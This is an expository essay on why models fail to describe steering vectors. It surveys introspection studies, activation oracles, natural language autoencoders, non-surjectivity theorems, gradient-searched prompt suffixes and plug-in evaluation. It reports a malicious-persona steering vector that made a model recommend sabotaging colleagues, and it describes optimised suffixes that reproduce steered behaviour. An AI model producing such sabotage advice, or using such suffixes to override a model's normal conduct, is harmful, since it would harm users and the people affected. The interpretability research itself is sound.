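# Why a Model May Fail to Describe a Steering Vector: Rival Explanations and the Controls That Separate Them

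## Steering vectors, verbalizers and the inference from a failed description

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state to change its behavior. For example, a vector can make a model answer in German, flatter the user, or refuse requests it would normally grant. Researchers have tried to get descriptions of these vectors in words, either by questioning the steered model or by training a second model to describe them, but these attempts often fail. A failure may mean that the vector's effect is ineffable, meaning that it has no good description. There are several other possible causes, most of them more mundane, and published experiments contain examples of nearly all of these.

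### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (26 in Google's small Gemma-2-2B model). At each layer and token position, the model holds a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long, called the activation. Every layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so the activation is a running sum. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) explains that this makes steering possible, because anything a researcher adds at one layer carries forward to all the later ones.

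The most widely used way to build the vector, according to Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, is the difference of means. The researcher collects texts that show some behaviour and texts that don't, runs the model on both sets, and records the activation h at a chosen layer and position. The vector is the average over the first set minus the average over the second:

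v = mean(h, behaviour present) − mean(h, behaviour absent)

To steer, the researcher replaces h with h + αv at one token position or at all of them while the model generates text. The multiplier α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

For the German vector, Akar paired German versions of questions and answers from the Dolly instruction dataset with their English counterparts, recorded the activation at the second-to-last token of each answer, and averaged the German-minus-English differences. Akar had started with Turkish but found the models' knowledge of it too limited. A German-minus-English difference also contains whatever sets English apart from other languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) instead builds its language vectors by contrasting one language with all the others in the data.

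Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an activation had only three entries and that the averages were (2, 1, 5) for German text and (2, 4, 1) for English. Then v = (0, −3, 4), which has length 5. Adding v at strength 1 to the activation (6, 6, 7), which has length 11, gives (6, 3, 11). The added vector is almost half as long as the original activation. At strength 4 it would be nearly twice as long, and the result might be unlike any activation the model produces on ordinary text.

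A strength is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical length, or norm, of the activations. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) rescales each vector to a chosen multiple of the average activation norm. Other experiments multiply the raw difference by some number, so a "strength of 4" in one paper and a "strength of 1" in another may change the activations by the same amount.

The target of a description is the change in behaviour that the vector produces, which may differ from the concept the researcher had in mind when choosing the texts. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments on two models and five traits, many geometrically different vectors produced the same outputs. It concludes that behaviour alone does not show which concept a vector represents. A description of the German vector therefore has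 to get the German answers right, but it does not have to identify Akar's dataset.

### Three kinds of verbalizer

A verbalizer is whatever describes the steering vector. The simplest one is the steered model itself, whose self-report requires no training for the task. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made vectors for 50 ordinary words by recording a model's activation after a prompt of the form "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its network, added the vector, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, detected and named the word in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without a vector, it never claimed to detect an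 injected thought.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the researcher writes a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?", puts placeholder tokens in front of it, and adds the activation at those positions. The training set had about a million examples, ranging from yes/no classification to guessing the text that came before or after the activation. A steering vector is usually a difference between activations. The training set contained no such differences, but the oracle could still read some of them. When the oracle was given the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, its answers helped an auditing agent reach an average score equivalent to naming the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. Karvonen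 and colleagues also observed that the oracle often guessed wrong. It has not been trained to express uncertainty, so it answers regardless.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. One model turns the activation into text, another turns the text back into an activation, and the two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found the descriptions useful for auditing models before release. They also found many confabulations, meaning fluent claims that neither the activation nor its context supports.

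Both trained verbalizers rescale their input to a set length. For a bare steering vector, this keeps the direction but discards the strength, even though the same vector can have quite different effects when weak and when strong. A researcher can instead add the vector to an ordinary activation and have the verbalizer describe the sum, but then the description also has to cover the text the model was processing.

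### What a failed description looks like

The simplest failure is denial, where the model answers that it detects nothing. Lindsey saw this mostly at low strengths, where the vector may be too weak to notice. However, the text of some denials is evidence against them. With the vector for "ocean" in place, one reply said there was no injected thought and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths the model often produced garbled text, which a grader can't assess.

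Wrong answers are also common. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. They sorted the coherent replies by whether the model claimed to detect something, then sorted those claims into correct, wrong and vague (reporting an injected thought without saying what it is about). At the layer with the most detections, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect something in 53.9% of trials. It named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong names, 3,542 were "apple". We can learn about the model's habits from a guess it repeats for hundreds of different vectors, but almost nothing about any one vector.

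The hardest failure to spot is a fluent, plausible answer that does not reproduce the effect. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found cases of this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, which studies new words instead of steering vectors. They added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT and adjusted only the numbers that represent it, until asking for that kind of answer produced the behaviour they wanted. Then they asked the model what the word meant and used its reply as a prompt in place of the word, which they call plug-in evaluation. One new word made the model use "like" far more often than usual. The word closed 103% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples, while the model's description of it closed only 32%. This was the worst result relative to the word itself. Most descriptions worked in this setting, and they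 closed an average of 83% of the gap over all seven concepts, against 92% for the words.

### The argument for ineffability

If none of a verbalizer's descriptions of a vector pass the test, we need six premises to conclude that the vector is ineffable. For each premise, there is a rival explanation of the failure under which that premise is false.

| Premise | Rival reading |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The vector has a stable effect. | The vector does nothing reliable, so there is nothing to describe. |
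| 2. The effect is one thing. | The vector is mixed: it has several effects, or different ones on different prompts. |
| 3. The verbalizer received something it can read. | The activation is off-distribution, or the information is missing at the place where the verbalizer reads. |
| 4. The verbalizer would find a good description if one existed. | The verbalizer is weak. |
| 5. The verbalizer stated its description finely enough. | The description is right but too coarse. |
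| 6. The test would recognise a good description. | The test misjudged a description that was good. |

If all six premises hold, no good description exists, because a good one would have been found and would have passed. What counts as "good" depends on the language, the length allowed, the reader and the accuracy required. The argument is valid, but it needs every premise to be true. If six independent premises are each 90% likely, the probability that all of them hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. These premises are not really independent, since a vector with a weak effect is also likely to be hard to read, but the figure gives an idea of how much a defender of ineffability has to establish.

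The easiest control is to check that the vector has a stable effect, and some researchers do this routinely. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs on vectors for 58 concepts and excluded xylophones because that vector did not make the model talk about xylophones. Had they kept it, every failure to identify the concept would have counted against the NLA. They excluded only one vector, but these were single-word concepts, injected at a layer chosen for effective steering. Vectors for broader behaviours are less dependable. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) measured steerability in six models and 38 datasets, defining it as the slope of the model's preference for the target answer against steering strength. It correlated at r = 0.76 with a signal-to-noise ratio, the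 squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the two sets of activations. Anyone who builds a vector from a difference of means can compute that ratio before asking for a description.

Taking a difference of means naturally produces mixed vectors, because it captures everything that differs between the two sets of texts. Akar's German examples had German questions as well as German answers, so the vector may encode the user's language along with the language of the reply. Bhattarai and Alhanai warn that other factors that co-occur in the data can contaminate the direction. To address this, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* splits a vector into several basis vectors, steers with each one separately, and has a language model describe the difference between the steered and unsteered answers. A vector that no single short description fits might therefore be a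 sum of several vectors that can each be described.

With the same vector and the same verbalizer, the layer from which activations are read can determine whether the verbalizer names the concept. Bazzani and Mossing injected concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and used an NLA trained on activations from layer 24. The NLA named the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 activations than from layer 24 activations, which is a little surprising given its training. The concept may have faded or changed form by layer 24, but it would take an experiment to tell. Steering strength can also cause problems. Vogels and colleagues warn that steering too strongly can push activations outside their natural distribution.

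There is good evidence that verbalizers are weak, at least for self-report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning brought a model to 71.2% correct identification on concepts it had not trained on. Lindsey's 20% came from a different model, so the two figures are not a controlled comparison. Still, if modest training makes most such concepts reportable, an untrained model's failure to report a concept is weak evidence that the concept is ineffable. NLAs can miss information too. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an NLA may leave something out because mentioning it does not help to rebuild the activation, or because the NLA has not yet learned to report it. Their NLA's scores on injected concepts kept rising for most of training, which fits the second explanation.

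A description can also be true but too vague. "Answers in a foreign language" is true of both the German vector and a French one, so it would fail a test that requires telling them apart. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the NLA made fewer of them, apparently because it had become vaguer. For a text about a university's Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA mentioned Korean clubs, lunch events and the wrong universities. The one trained with the penalty began with an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation".

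Finally, a test that compares meanings may wrongly reject a description that a test of behaviour would accept. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms. One of them was "lack". Most human judges would mark that wrong, so a researcher who relied only on them would have recorded a failure. Yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and "lack" also shortened the replies of a different Google model. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

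Builders of verbalizers face the same ambiguity. On one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% over training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the activation lacks the information, the evaluation is noisy, or the information is difficult to verbalize "even for a perfect AV" (the AV is the half of the NLA that writes the text). Only the last is close to ineffability, and they don't say which is correct.

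### Why the question matters

If a vector's effect has a good description, one can usually put that description in the prompt instead of steering. This requires no access to the model's activations, and anyone can read the instruction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared the two methods on several kinds of target. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, where prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9, but only 51.4 on imitating public figures, where prompting scored 89.1. People can name all of these targets, and steering ranged from slightly better than prompting to much worse. The case for steering should be strongest for effects that words can't describe, if there are any.

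Steering can produce activations that no prompt can reach and still have an effect that is easy to put into words. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering produces. Roughly, the possible prompts are countable, so the activations they lead to are scattered points in a continuous space, and adding a vector has probability zero of landing on one. The theorem concerns only exact equality of activations, and it applies to the German vector as much as to any other. Yet "Answer in German" describes that vector's effect well, and Akar used automated search to find strings of tokens that reproduced its behaviour almost perfectly.

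The right response to a failure also depends on its cause. If the verbalizer is weak, more training may be enough. If existing vocabulary lacks the words, one could keep the vector without describing it, or teach models new words, as the position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes. The cause also matters for auditing, because Anthropic has used NLA descriptions to look for hidden behaviour before releasing a model, and those descriptions would miss an effect that no text can convey, however good the NLA became.

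## What it would mean for a target to be ineffable

Whether a steering vector's effect is ineffable depends on the language of the description, how long it can be, who reads it, and how accurate it must be. For example, "Answers in German" conveys the effect of a vector that makes a model answer in German, but only to people who read English.

### A relative definition

Let S(d) be the share of the target that a particular reader gets from a description d, from 0 for nothing to 1 for all of it. If the reader is a language model, a researcher can estimate S(d) by plug-in evaluation, with d as the prompt. If the reader is a person, the researcher can ask that person to predict what the steered model will do. Relative to a language L, a length limit of n tokens, that reader and an accuracy a, the target is ineffable if

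S(d) < a for every description d in L of at most n tokens

and effable if at least one description reaches a. Allowing longer descriptions or adding words to the language can only make more targets effable, and demanding more accuracy can only make fewer of them effable. Changing the reader can go either way. The machine-only synonym "lack" conveys brevity to Gemma but not to most people, while people understand some descriptions that a model can't act on.

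Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, draws a similar distinction about facts in general, between those that are merely too long to state and those that humans could not represent even with unlimited time and memory. The exact distance between every pair of sand grains on Earth is a fact of the first kind. We could state any one of these distances, but with about 10²⁴ grains, nobody would ever finish stating them all.

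A steering vector's effect can be ineffable only in the sense that a full description would be too long. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite. In principle, one could write down how the vector changes the probability of each next token after every prompt, to any number of decimal places. The result would be extremely long, but each line would be an ordinary English sentence. Any target can therefore be described if there is no limit on length and the reader can get through it all, so a claim that a target is ineffable is meaningful only if it specifies a length limit.

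Whether a target is ineffable also depends on who reads the description. An English description could list the steering vector's entries, which are a few thousand numbers. A program could rebuild the vector from this list and steer with it, but a person could not tell from the list what the vector does.

Whether a target is ineffable also depends on how accurate a description has to be. Hofweber notes that if only I can express the fact that I am hungry now, then ineffable facts are everywhere but uninteresting, and so chooses a coarser notion of a fact. Similarly, if a description had to make the model reproduce the steered replies word for word, almost every target would be ineffable. If an accuracy of 0.3 is enough, the "like" word target is effable, because the description of it closed 32% of the gap. We can't tell from this result whether some other description would reach 0.9.

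Hofweber also doesn't count pictures as descriptions, since a photograph can represent something that nobody can put into words. In steering, the closest equivalent to a picture is a list of sample replies. A reader may pick up the pattern from the samples even though none of them states it, so a researcher has to decide in advance whether such a list counts as a description.

People could easily mistake two other things for ineffability. First, a target may have a description that nobody knows yet. Nobody knows whether the number of grains of sand on Earth was odd or even on a given day in 1923, but both possibilities are easy to state. Second, words may describe an effect without causing it. Hofweber's example is that no words may get you onto the last flight home, but this doesn't limit what language can describe. The same happens with language models. In a test in *We Can't Understand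 AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a Gemma model never complied with requests for replies of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Any person would understand these requests, but if we scored them only by Gemma's replies, we would call the target ineffable.

### Five claims about what prompts can't do

Someone who says that no prompt can do what a steering vector does may mean any of five things.

| Claim | What would refute it |
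| --- | --- |
| No prompt reproduces the steered activations exactly. | One prompt with identical activations |
| No prompt reproduces the steered activations nearly. | One prompt whose activations are within a stated distance |
| No prompt reproduces the behaviour. | One prompt, readable or not, that makes the unsteered model behave like the steered one |
| No prompt that people can read reproduces the behaviour. | One readable prompt of any length |
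| No short prompt that people can read reproduces the behaviour. | One readable prompt below a stated length |

The middle claim in the table is the strongest. If no prompt at all reproduces the behaviour, then no readable or short prompt does. No prompt can come very close to the steered activations either, because nearly identical activations lead to nearly identical next-token probabilities. The top and bottom claims are the weakest, and neither implies the other. For the German vector, the top claim is true and the bottom one is false.

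Evidence for the claim about exact activations is therefore not evidence for the claims about behaviour. The difference is easy to miss because "no prompt can do this" is a natural summary of each of the five claims.

### Why no prompt gives exactly the steered activations

Countably many prompts can't fill a continuous space of activations. This is roughly the first of three theorems by Mishra and colleagues, and it applies to random vectors. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token prompts, but the argument would hold even if prompts could be arbitrarily long. One could still number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and their activations would take up no volume.

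Researchers compute real steering vectors from the model's own activations rather than drawing them at random, so adding one to a prompt's activation could give exactly the activation for another prompt. This would happen if each of the two sets of texts contained a single prompt. The difference of means would be the activation for prompt B minus the activation for prompt A, and adding it to the activation for A would give the activation for B. The second theorem covers difference-of-means vectors and excludes this case by requiring at least two prompts in each set. It also assumes that the prompts vary in length and tokens.

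To prove it, Mishra and colleagues borrow a method from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, who showed that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activation. Take the squared distance between one prompt's ordinary activation r′ and another prompt's steered activation, r + v, as a function of the model's weights Θ:

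g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

A transformer's operations are smooth enough that g is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. One setting of the weights where g isn't zero is enough to rule out the first case, and Mishra and colleagues construct one for each way in which two prompts can differ. A model that starts with random weights and is trained for a finite number of steps therefore has probability zero of ending up with weights where g is zero. "Almost surely" refers to this random choice of weights, not to a random choice of prompts.

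One of the theorem's assumptions, as written, is too strong for chat models. It requires that no position hold the same token in every prompt of a set, but a chat template starts every prompt with the same tokens. The construction seems to need a much weaker assumption, so the theorem probably still holds.

One could also force a match by setting the vector equal to the difference between two prompts' activations. By the third theorem, the match almost surely fails at the next token if the same vector is still applied. A prompt could reproduce a whole steered reply only if an event of probability zero occurred at every step.

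These theorems are about models that compute with real numbers, but computers round. An activation of 2,000 numbers at 16 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more 2,000-token prompts than that, so some of them must share a final activation. Counting alone therefore can't exclude an exact match on a real machine. Mishra and colleagues say their theory leaves out rounding, though they got similar experimental results with a model whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits. I don't think this gap matters much, since a match that exists only because of rounding would be useless as a description.

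### What the inversion test adds

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts with SipIt, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering a prompt from its activations. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SipIt can recover the prompt one token at a time. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. With a vocabulary of V tokens, recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T × V tries, whereas trying every whole prompt would take V^T.

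Nikolaou and colleagues tested the algorithm on ordinary activations from GPT-2 Small and recovered all 100 of their 20-token test prompts exactly, averaging 28 seconds each. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two prompts with the same final activation.

Mishra and colleagues used SipIt to recover prompts from the activations of three small chat models. It recovered every prompt from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for all models and all prompts. When they steered Llama-3.2-1B with a vector for a malicious persona and asked how to get ahead quickly in a career, it recommended sabotaging anyone who stood in the way. They then picked the token whose activation was nearest to the steered one at each position, which gave back the original question word for word. The unsteered model answered that question with ordinary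 advice about clear goals and a strong network. In most of their other attempts, the nearest tokens also spelled out the original prompt.

The failure at the first token is less informative than it sounds. The first activation depends on only one token, so it can take at most as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Adding almost any vector, including a random one, would produce an activation that matches none of them. The test also compares prompts position by position, and Mishra and colleagues steer at every position. An instruction at the end of a prompt can't change the activations of the tokens before it. Adding "Answer in German" at the end would therefore fail this test even if it reproduced the steered behaviour perfectly.

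There is also a simple reason why the nearest tokens give back the original prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still finds the right token after a disturbance shorter than half the distance between the two closest candidates. A longer vector can leave the token unchanged too. If r is the original activation and r′ is the activation with a different token in that position, then r + v is closer to r′ than to r only if

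v · (r′ − r) > ½ ‖r′ − r‖²

A different token becomes the nearest only if swapping it in would move the activation far enough in the direction of v. Mishra and colleagues found that the original tokens mostly stayed nearest even at high steering strengths. This suggests that changing one token rarely reproduces the vector's effect. The finding doesn't show whether adding a sentence would.

Near matches are still an open question, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. When they filled Llama's prompt with examples of the steered behaviour, the model behaved more like the steered model, but its activations moved further from the steered activations.

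Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove a result in the other direction, from prompts to steering. It concerns an attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between positions. Under certain conditions, changing the activation of one existing token gives the head exactly the output that adding a token to the prompt would have given. The match can become inexact as the activation of the token that reads this output changes, but the error is at most proportional to the distance from the set where the match is exact. The result holds for one layer with the rest of the context fixed, and the required change depends on the prompt. It doesn't show that a given steering vector has a prompt that nearly matches it, but it is evidence against the idea that prompts and steering act on a model in completely unrelated ways.

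### Prompts that reproduce the German vector's behaviour

To find out whether an effect has a description, it is more useful to look for a prompt that reproduces the behaviour, and Akar did this for the German vector in a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich. A chat template puts a few fixed tokens between the user's text and the model's reply. Akar added the vector at these positions in four layers, at strength 2, and recorded the activations t. The next step was to search for a suffix s, a string of 20 tokens after the user's text, whose own activations a(s) at the same positions came as close as possible to t. The search minimised

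L(s) = Σ ‖a(s) − t‖²

where the sum runs over the four layers and the fixed positions. It began with a row of x's. At each of 250 steps, it used gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tried 512 versions of the suffix that each differed in one token, and kept the best. Akar then removed the vector, gave the model the prompt with its suffix, and counted a reply as German if a language detector said so and it wasn't just repeating itself.

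| What the model received | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The steering vector | 90.0% | – | – |
| A suffix searched for each prompt | 86.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| The same, but starting from "Please answer in German" | 86.7% | 90.0% | 100% |
| One suffix for all prompts, on new prompts | 73.3% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| One suffix, rewritten by GPT-5.5 halfway through the search, on new prompts | 96.7% | – | 100% |
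| One suffix, rewritten by GPT-5.5 at the end | 70.0% | – | 93.3% |

On Gemma, the vector produced German for 27 of the 30 test prompts and the suffixes did so for 26. With so few prompts, the true rate for the suffixes could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%, but even the low end would refute the claim that no prompt reproduces the behaviour. The test is lenient, since the detector checks only the language of the reply and not whether it otherwise resembles the steered one.

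However, these suffixes are poor descriptions of the vector. Each is specific to a single prompt, so together they are more like the sentence-by-sentence list of everything the vector does than a summary of it. They are also mostly unreadable. Akar addressed the first problem by searching for one suffix that worked on 20 training prompts at once, but it did somewhat worse on new prompts than the separate suffixes.

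Halfway through the search, Akar asked GPT-5.5 to make the suffix readable by rewriting it as fluent text of the same length. The final suffix produced German for 96.7% of new prompts on Gemma-2-2B, slightly more than the vector did on its own test prompts. It also produced German for all the new prompts on the larger Gemma-2-9B, where the suffix without a rewrite had reached only 5% on the training prompts. The rewrite probably introduced something closer to an ordinary instruction, which a different model could also follow.

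The 96.7% shouldn't be read as the score of a readable description, because the search continued for another 125 steps after the rewrite, replacing tokens without regard for whether the text still made sense. Better evidence against the claim that no short, readable prompt works comes from a variant in which GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix only at the end, so that the model received the rewritten text itself. This variant scored 70.0% on Gemma-2-2B and 93.3% on Llama-3.2-3B. When Llama-3.1-8B did the final rewrite for Gemma instead of GPT-5.5, the score was 0%. A researcher who had tried only the weaker rewriter might have concluded that readable text couldn't reproduce the suffix's effect.

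The run that began from "Please answer in German" doesn't settle the matter, because the search was free to replace every word of the instruction. Starting from the instruction made no difference on two models and slightly lowered the score on the others, from 96.7% to 90.0% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 96.7% to 93.3% on Qwen3-4B. Akar concludes that the search doesn't preserve coherence between tokens. The thesis gives no score for the plain instruction without a search, which would have been the most direct test of a human description. I'd guess that it would do well.

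Two further runs help interpret the nearest-token result of Mishra and colleagues. In the first, Akar replaced the 20 tokens with 20 freely adjustable vectors, which needn't correspond to any words. At strength 1, these produced German for 96.7% of prompts on Gemma. Akar then replaced each vector with the nearest real token, and the resulting text produced no German at all. The ordinary search had already found strings of real tokens that produce German in this model, so taking the nearest tokens is a bad way to look for a working prompt, and its failure is weak evidence that there isn't one. In the second run, Akar averaged the changes in activation that the suffixes caused and used the average as a steering vector. At strength 2, it produced German for 80% of prompts, so the suffixes and the original vector probably act on the model in at least partly the same way.

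The experiment can't show that every steering vector is like the German one, because the effect it studied has a name in every major language and Akar used mostly one random seed.

### Whether existing words are enough

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a position paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, makes the best case for expecting some vectors to be different. Its premise is that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so machines have some concepts that humans lack. One example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo won the game. Another is a set of chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to four top grandmasters. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap to widen as machines surpass humans, and propose to bridge it with new words.

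They argue that useful words sit at a middle level of abstraction. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never be used, while a word like "thing" applies so widely that it conveys little. If a machine's concept sits at a useful level where we have no word, we have to explain it from scratch each time. The same problem arises between human languages. The Dutch word *gezelligheid* means something like warmth and cosiness in company, and an English speaker has to paraphrase it.

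I find it plausible that such concepts exist, but the examples don't show that any of them are ineffable. According to the paper, people have yet to understand the general concept behind AlphaGo's move, which makes it unknown, like the number of grains of sand. The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts, so people could grasp them, whether or not anyone could have put them in a sentence. The paraphrase of *gezelligheid* conveys much of its meaning, even if a Dutch speaker would find it incomplete.

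In reply to the objection that we already have all the words we need, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in natural language, though the description might be long and cumbersome. Their complaint is that this is inconvenient. Without the word "house" we could still explain what a house is, but we would have to do it every time, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat". This supports only the claim that some targets have no *short* description in today's English.

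If a researcher trains a new word until it makes a model produce the target, then the target is effable to that model with a one-word description, but a person who sees the word won't understand the target any better until someone explains it. As the paper acknowledges, being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. The usefulness of a new word also doesn't show that the old ones were inadequate as descriptions. Many more of Gemma's replies met requests for a certain length when the requests contained a trained word, but the requests were already clear without it.

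The argument is probably stronger for some vectors than for others. A difference-of-means vector usually comes from texts people sorted by a behaviour they could already name, so we should initially expect it to have a description, even if it also picks up something else. We have less reason to expect an existing word to fit a direction that an algorithm finds without human labels.

### What success and failure can establish

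A single working description shows that a target is effable, but showing that it is ineffable requires ruling out every description up to the stated length. *Ineffability and Philosophy*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Kukla, reports the conclusion that weak ineffability, relative to natural languages, is coherent and can be verified. Ineffability can be verified for steering vectors in principle, because the number of descriptions up to any given length is finite, but in practice this is feasible only for very short descriptions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one could test every one-token description, but there are about a billion two-token descriptions and about 10⁹⁰ twenty-token descriptions.

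A successful description should also be tested on prompts that were not used to find it. If a search tries many thousands of candidates on a few prompts, the best one may score well partly because of luck or quirks of those prompts. Akar's shared suffix for Gemma fell from 90.0% on the prompts used in the search to 73.3% on new ones. If a description passes on new prompts, the target is effable for that language, length, reader and accuracy, however many other attempts fail.

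Failures only bound how often a particular verbalizer succeeds. Suppose a researcher samples N descriptions independently from a verbalizer and none of them passes. We can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/N of the descriptions it writes for this vector would pass, or 0.3% for a thousand samples. A good description that this verbalizer would almost never write could still exist.

A guided search like Akar's doesn't even give us this bound, since its candidates aren't independent samples. It tried at most 128,000 versions of each suffix, a negligible fraction of the possibilities, and succeeded because the gradients guided it towards useful candidates. When Akar kept the same length, starting point and number of steps but searched for a suffix that made Gemma begin its reply with a fixed German sentence, the success rate was 36.7% instead of 86.7%, even though the behaviour was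 equally reachable both times.

The theorem about exact activations rules out infinitely many prompts without a search. But its proof relies on two points in a continuous space almost never coinciding, so it doesn't apply to claims about behaviour, because many different activations can produce the same behaviour. Those claims have to be tested by searching for a prompt, and the more often the same search succeeds on vectors that people can already describe, the more a failure should count.

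## Testing a description by using it as a prompt

A description's score in plug-in evaluation depends on the description, how well the model that receives it follows instructions, and what the researcher measures. The score can therefore be low for a correct description or high for a wrong one. The study that introduced the test contains examples of both.

That study, by Hewitt and colleagues, is about learned words, so it applies to steering vectors only by analogy. A learned word is also a vector, but it enters the model as one token of the prompt, and every layer processes it like any other word. A steering vector is added to the activations in a later layer, often at every position. Models may well be better at describing a vector that enters where words normally do, so the high scores below may not carry over to steering vectors. The test itself can still be used on them, because it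 only compares replies.

### The learned-word experiment

Hewitt and colleagues chose seven behaviours that are easy to name, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. For each behaviour, they took 700 questions from a public dataset and had a strong language model answer them with an extra instruction, such as "Be as concise as possible." They gave Gemma-3-4B-IT the same questions without that instruction. Each question instead ended with a request for that kind of answer, using a new word as the adjective. They trained the word's embedding (the numbers that represent it) until Gemma preferred the strong model's answers to its own default ones.

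To get a description, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma 12 questions about each new word. These covered synonyms, the character and tone of the responses, and an instruction that would cause the behaviour. They also wrote the first few words of each reply, so that Gemma would answer the question instead of just showing the behaviour. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a more powerful model, then condensed the 12 replies into one instruction, which replaced the new word in the test prompts. The researchers also tested single synonyms, for example by asking for "a detailed answer".

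The score is the share of the gap between default and training behaviour that the description closes:

score(d) = (x − b) / (t − b)

Here b is the average measurement for Gemma's default answers, t is the average for the training answers, and x is the average for Gemma's answers when it is given the description d. For example, "like" made up 0.3% of the words in Gemma's default answers, compared with 9.0% in the training answers and 3.1% with the description. The score is therefore (3.1 − 0.3)/(9.0 − 0.3), or 32%.

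| Behaviour | Measure | Default | Training answers | Learned word | Long description | First synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers | Words | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | Words | 787.1 | 90.1 | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | Sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Using "like" | Share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | Rating, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 100% | 17% |
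| Refusals | Rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | Rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | | | | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Single synonyms mostly work badly, and even their low average depends heavily on one success, "statement" for single-sentence answers. The other six average 15%.

The score can exceed 100%, and a higher score isn't always better. When the goal is short answers, an empty reply would score 113%. The word learned for that goal produced answers averaging 54 words and scored 105%. Its description produced answers less than half as long, averaging 22.6 words, but scored only slightly higher, at 110%. Capping every score at 100% lowers the average for the descriptions from 83% to 78%.

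The target t should come from the learned word's own behaviour, not from the training answers. The description of the long-answer word closed only 39% of the gap to the training answers, but the word itself closed only 36%, so the description reproduced the word's full effect. With the learned word's own behaviour as t, the descriptions close about 91% of the gap on average. For a steering vector, t should likewise come from the steered replies and not from the texts used to build the vector, since the description is meant to capture what the vector does.

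### Truth and score

A description is true, in the sense used here, if its words in their ordinary meaning fit what the vector does. For a true description to score high, the model has to turn it into the right replies, and the measure has to detect them. Either step can go wrong, so a description can score high or low whether or not it is true.

| | High score | Low score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True description | "A single, complete sentence", for single-sentence answers (98%) | "Detailed", for long answers (about zero) |
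| False description | Random words and strings, for wrong answers (127%) | "Solitary", for using "like" (2%) |

A description can score high without being true, because the score only reflects whether the text makes this model produce the measured change. If the score is low, the problem could be either the text or the model.

### An easy effect that Gemma failed to describe

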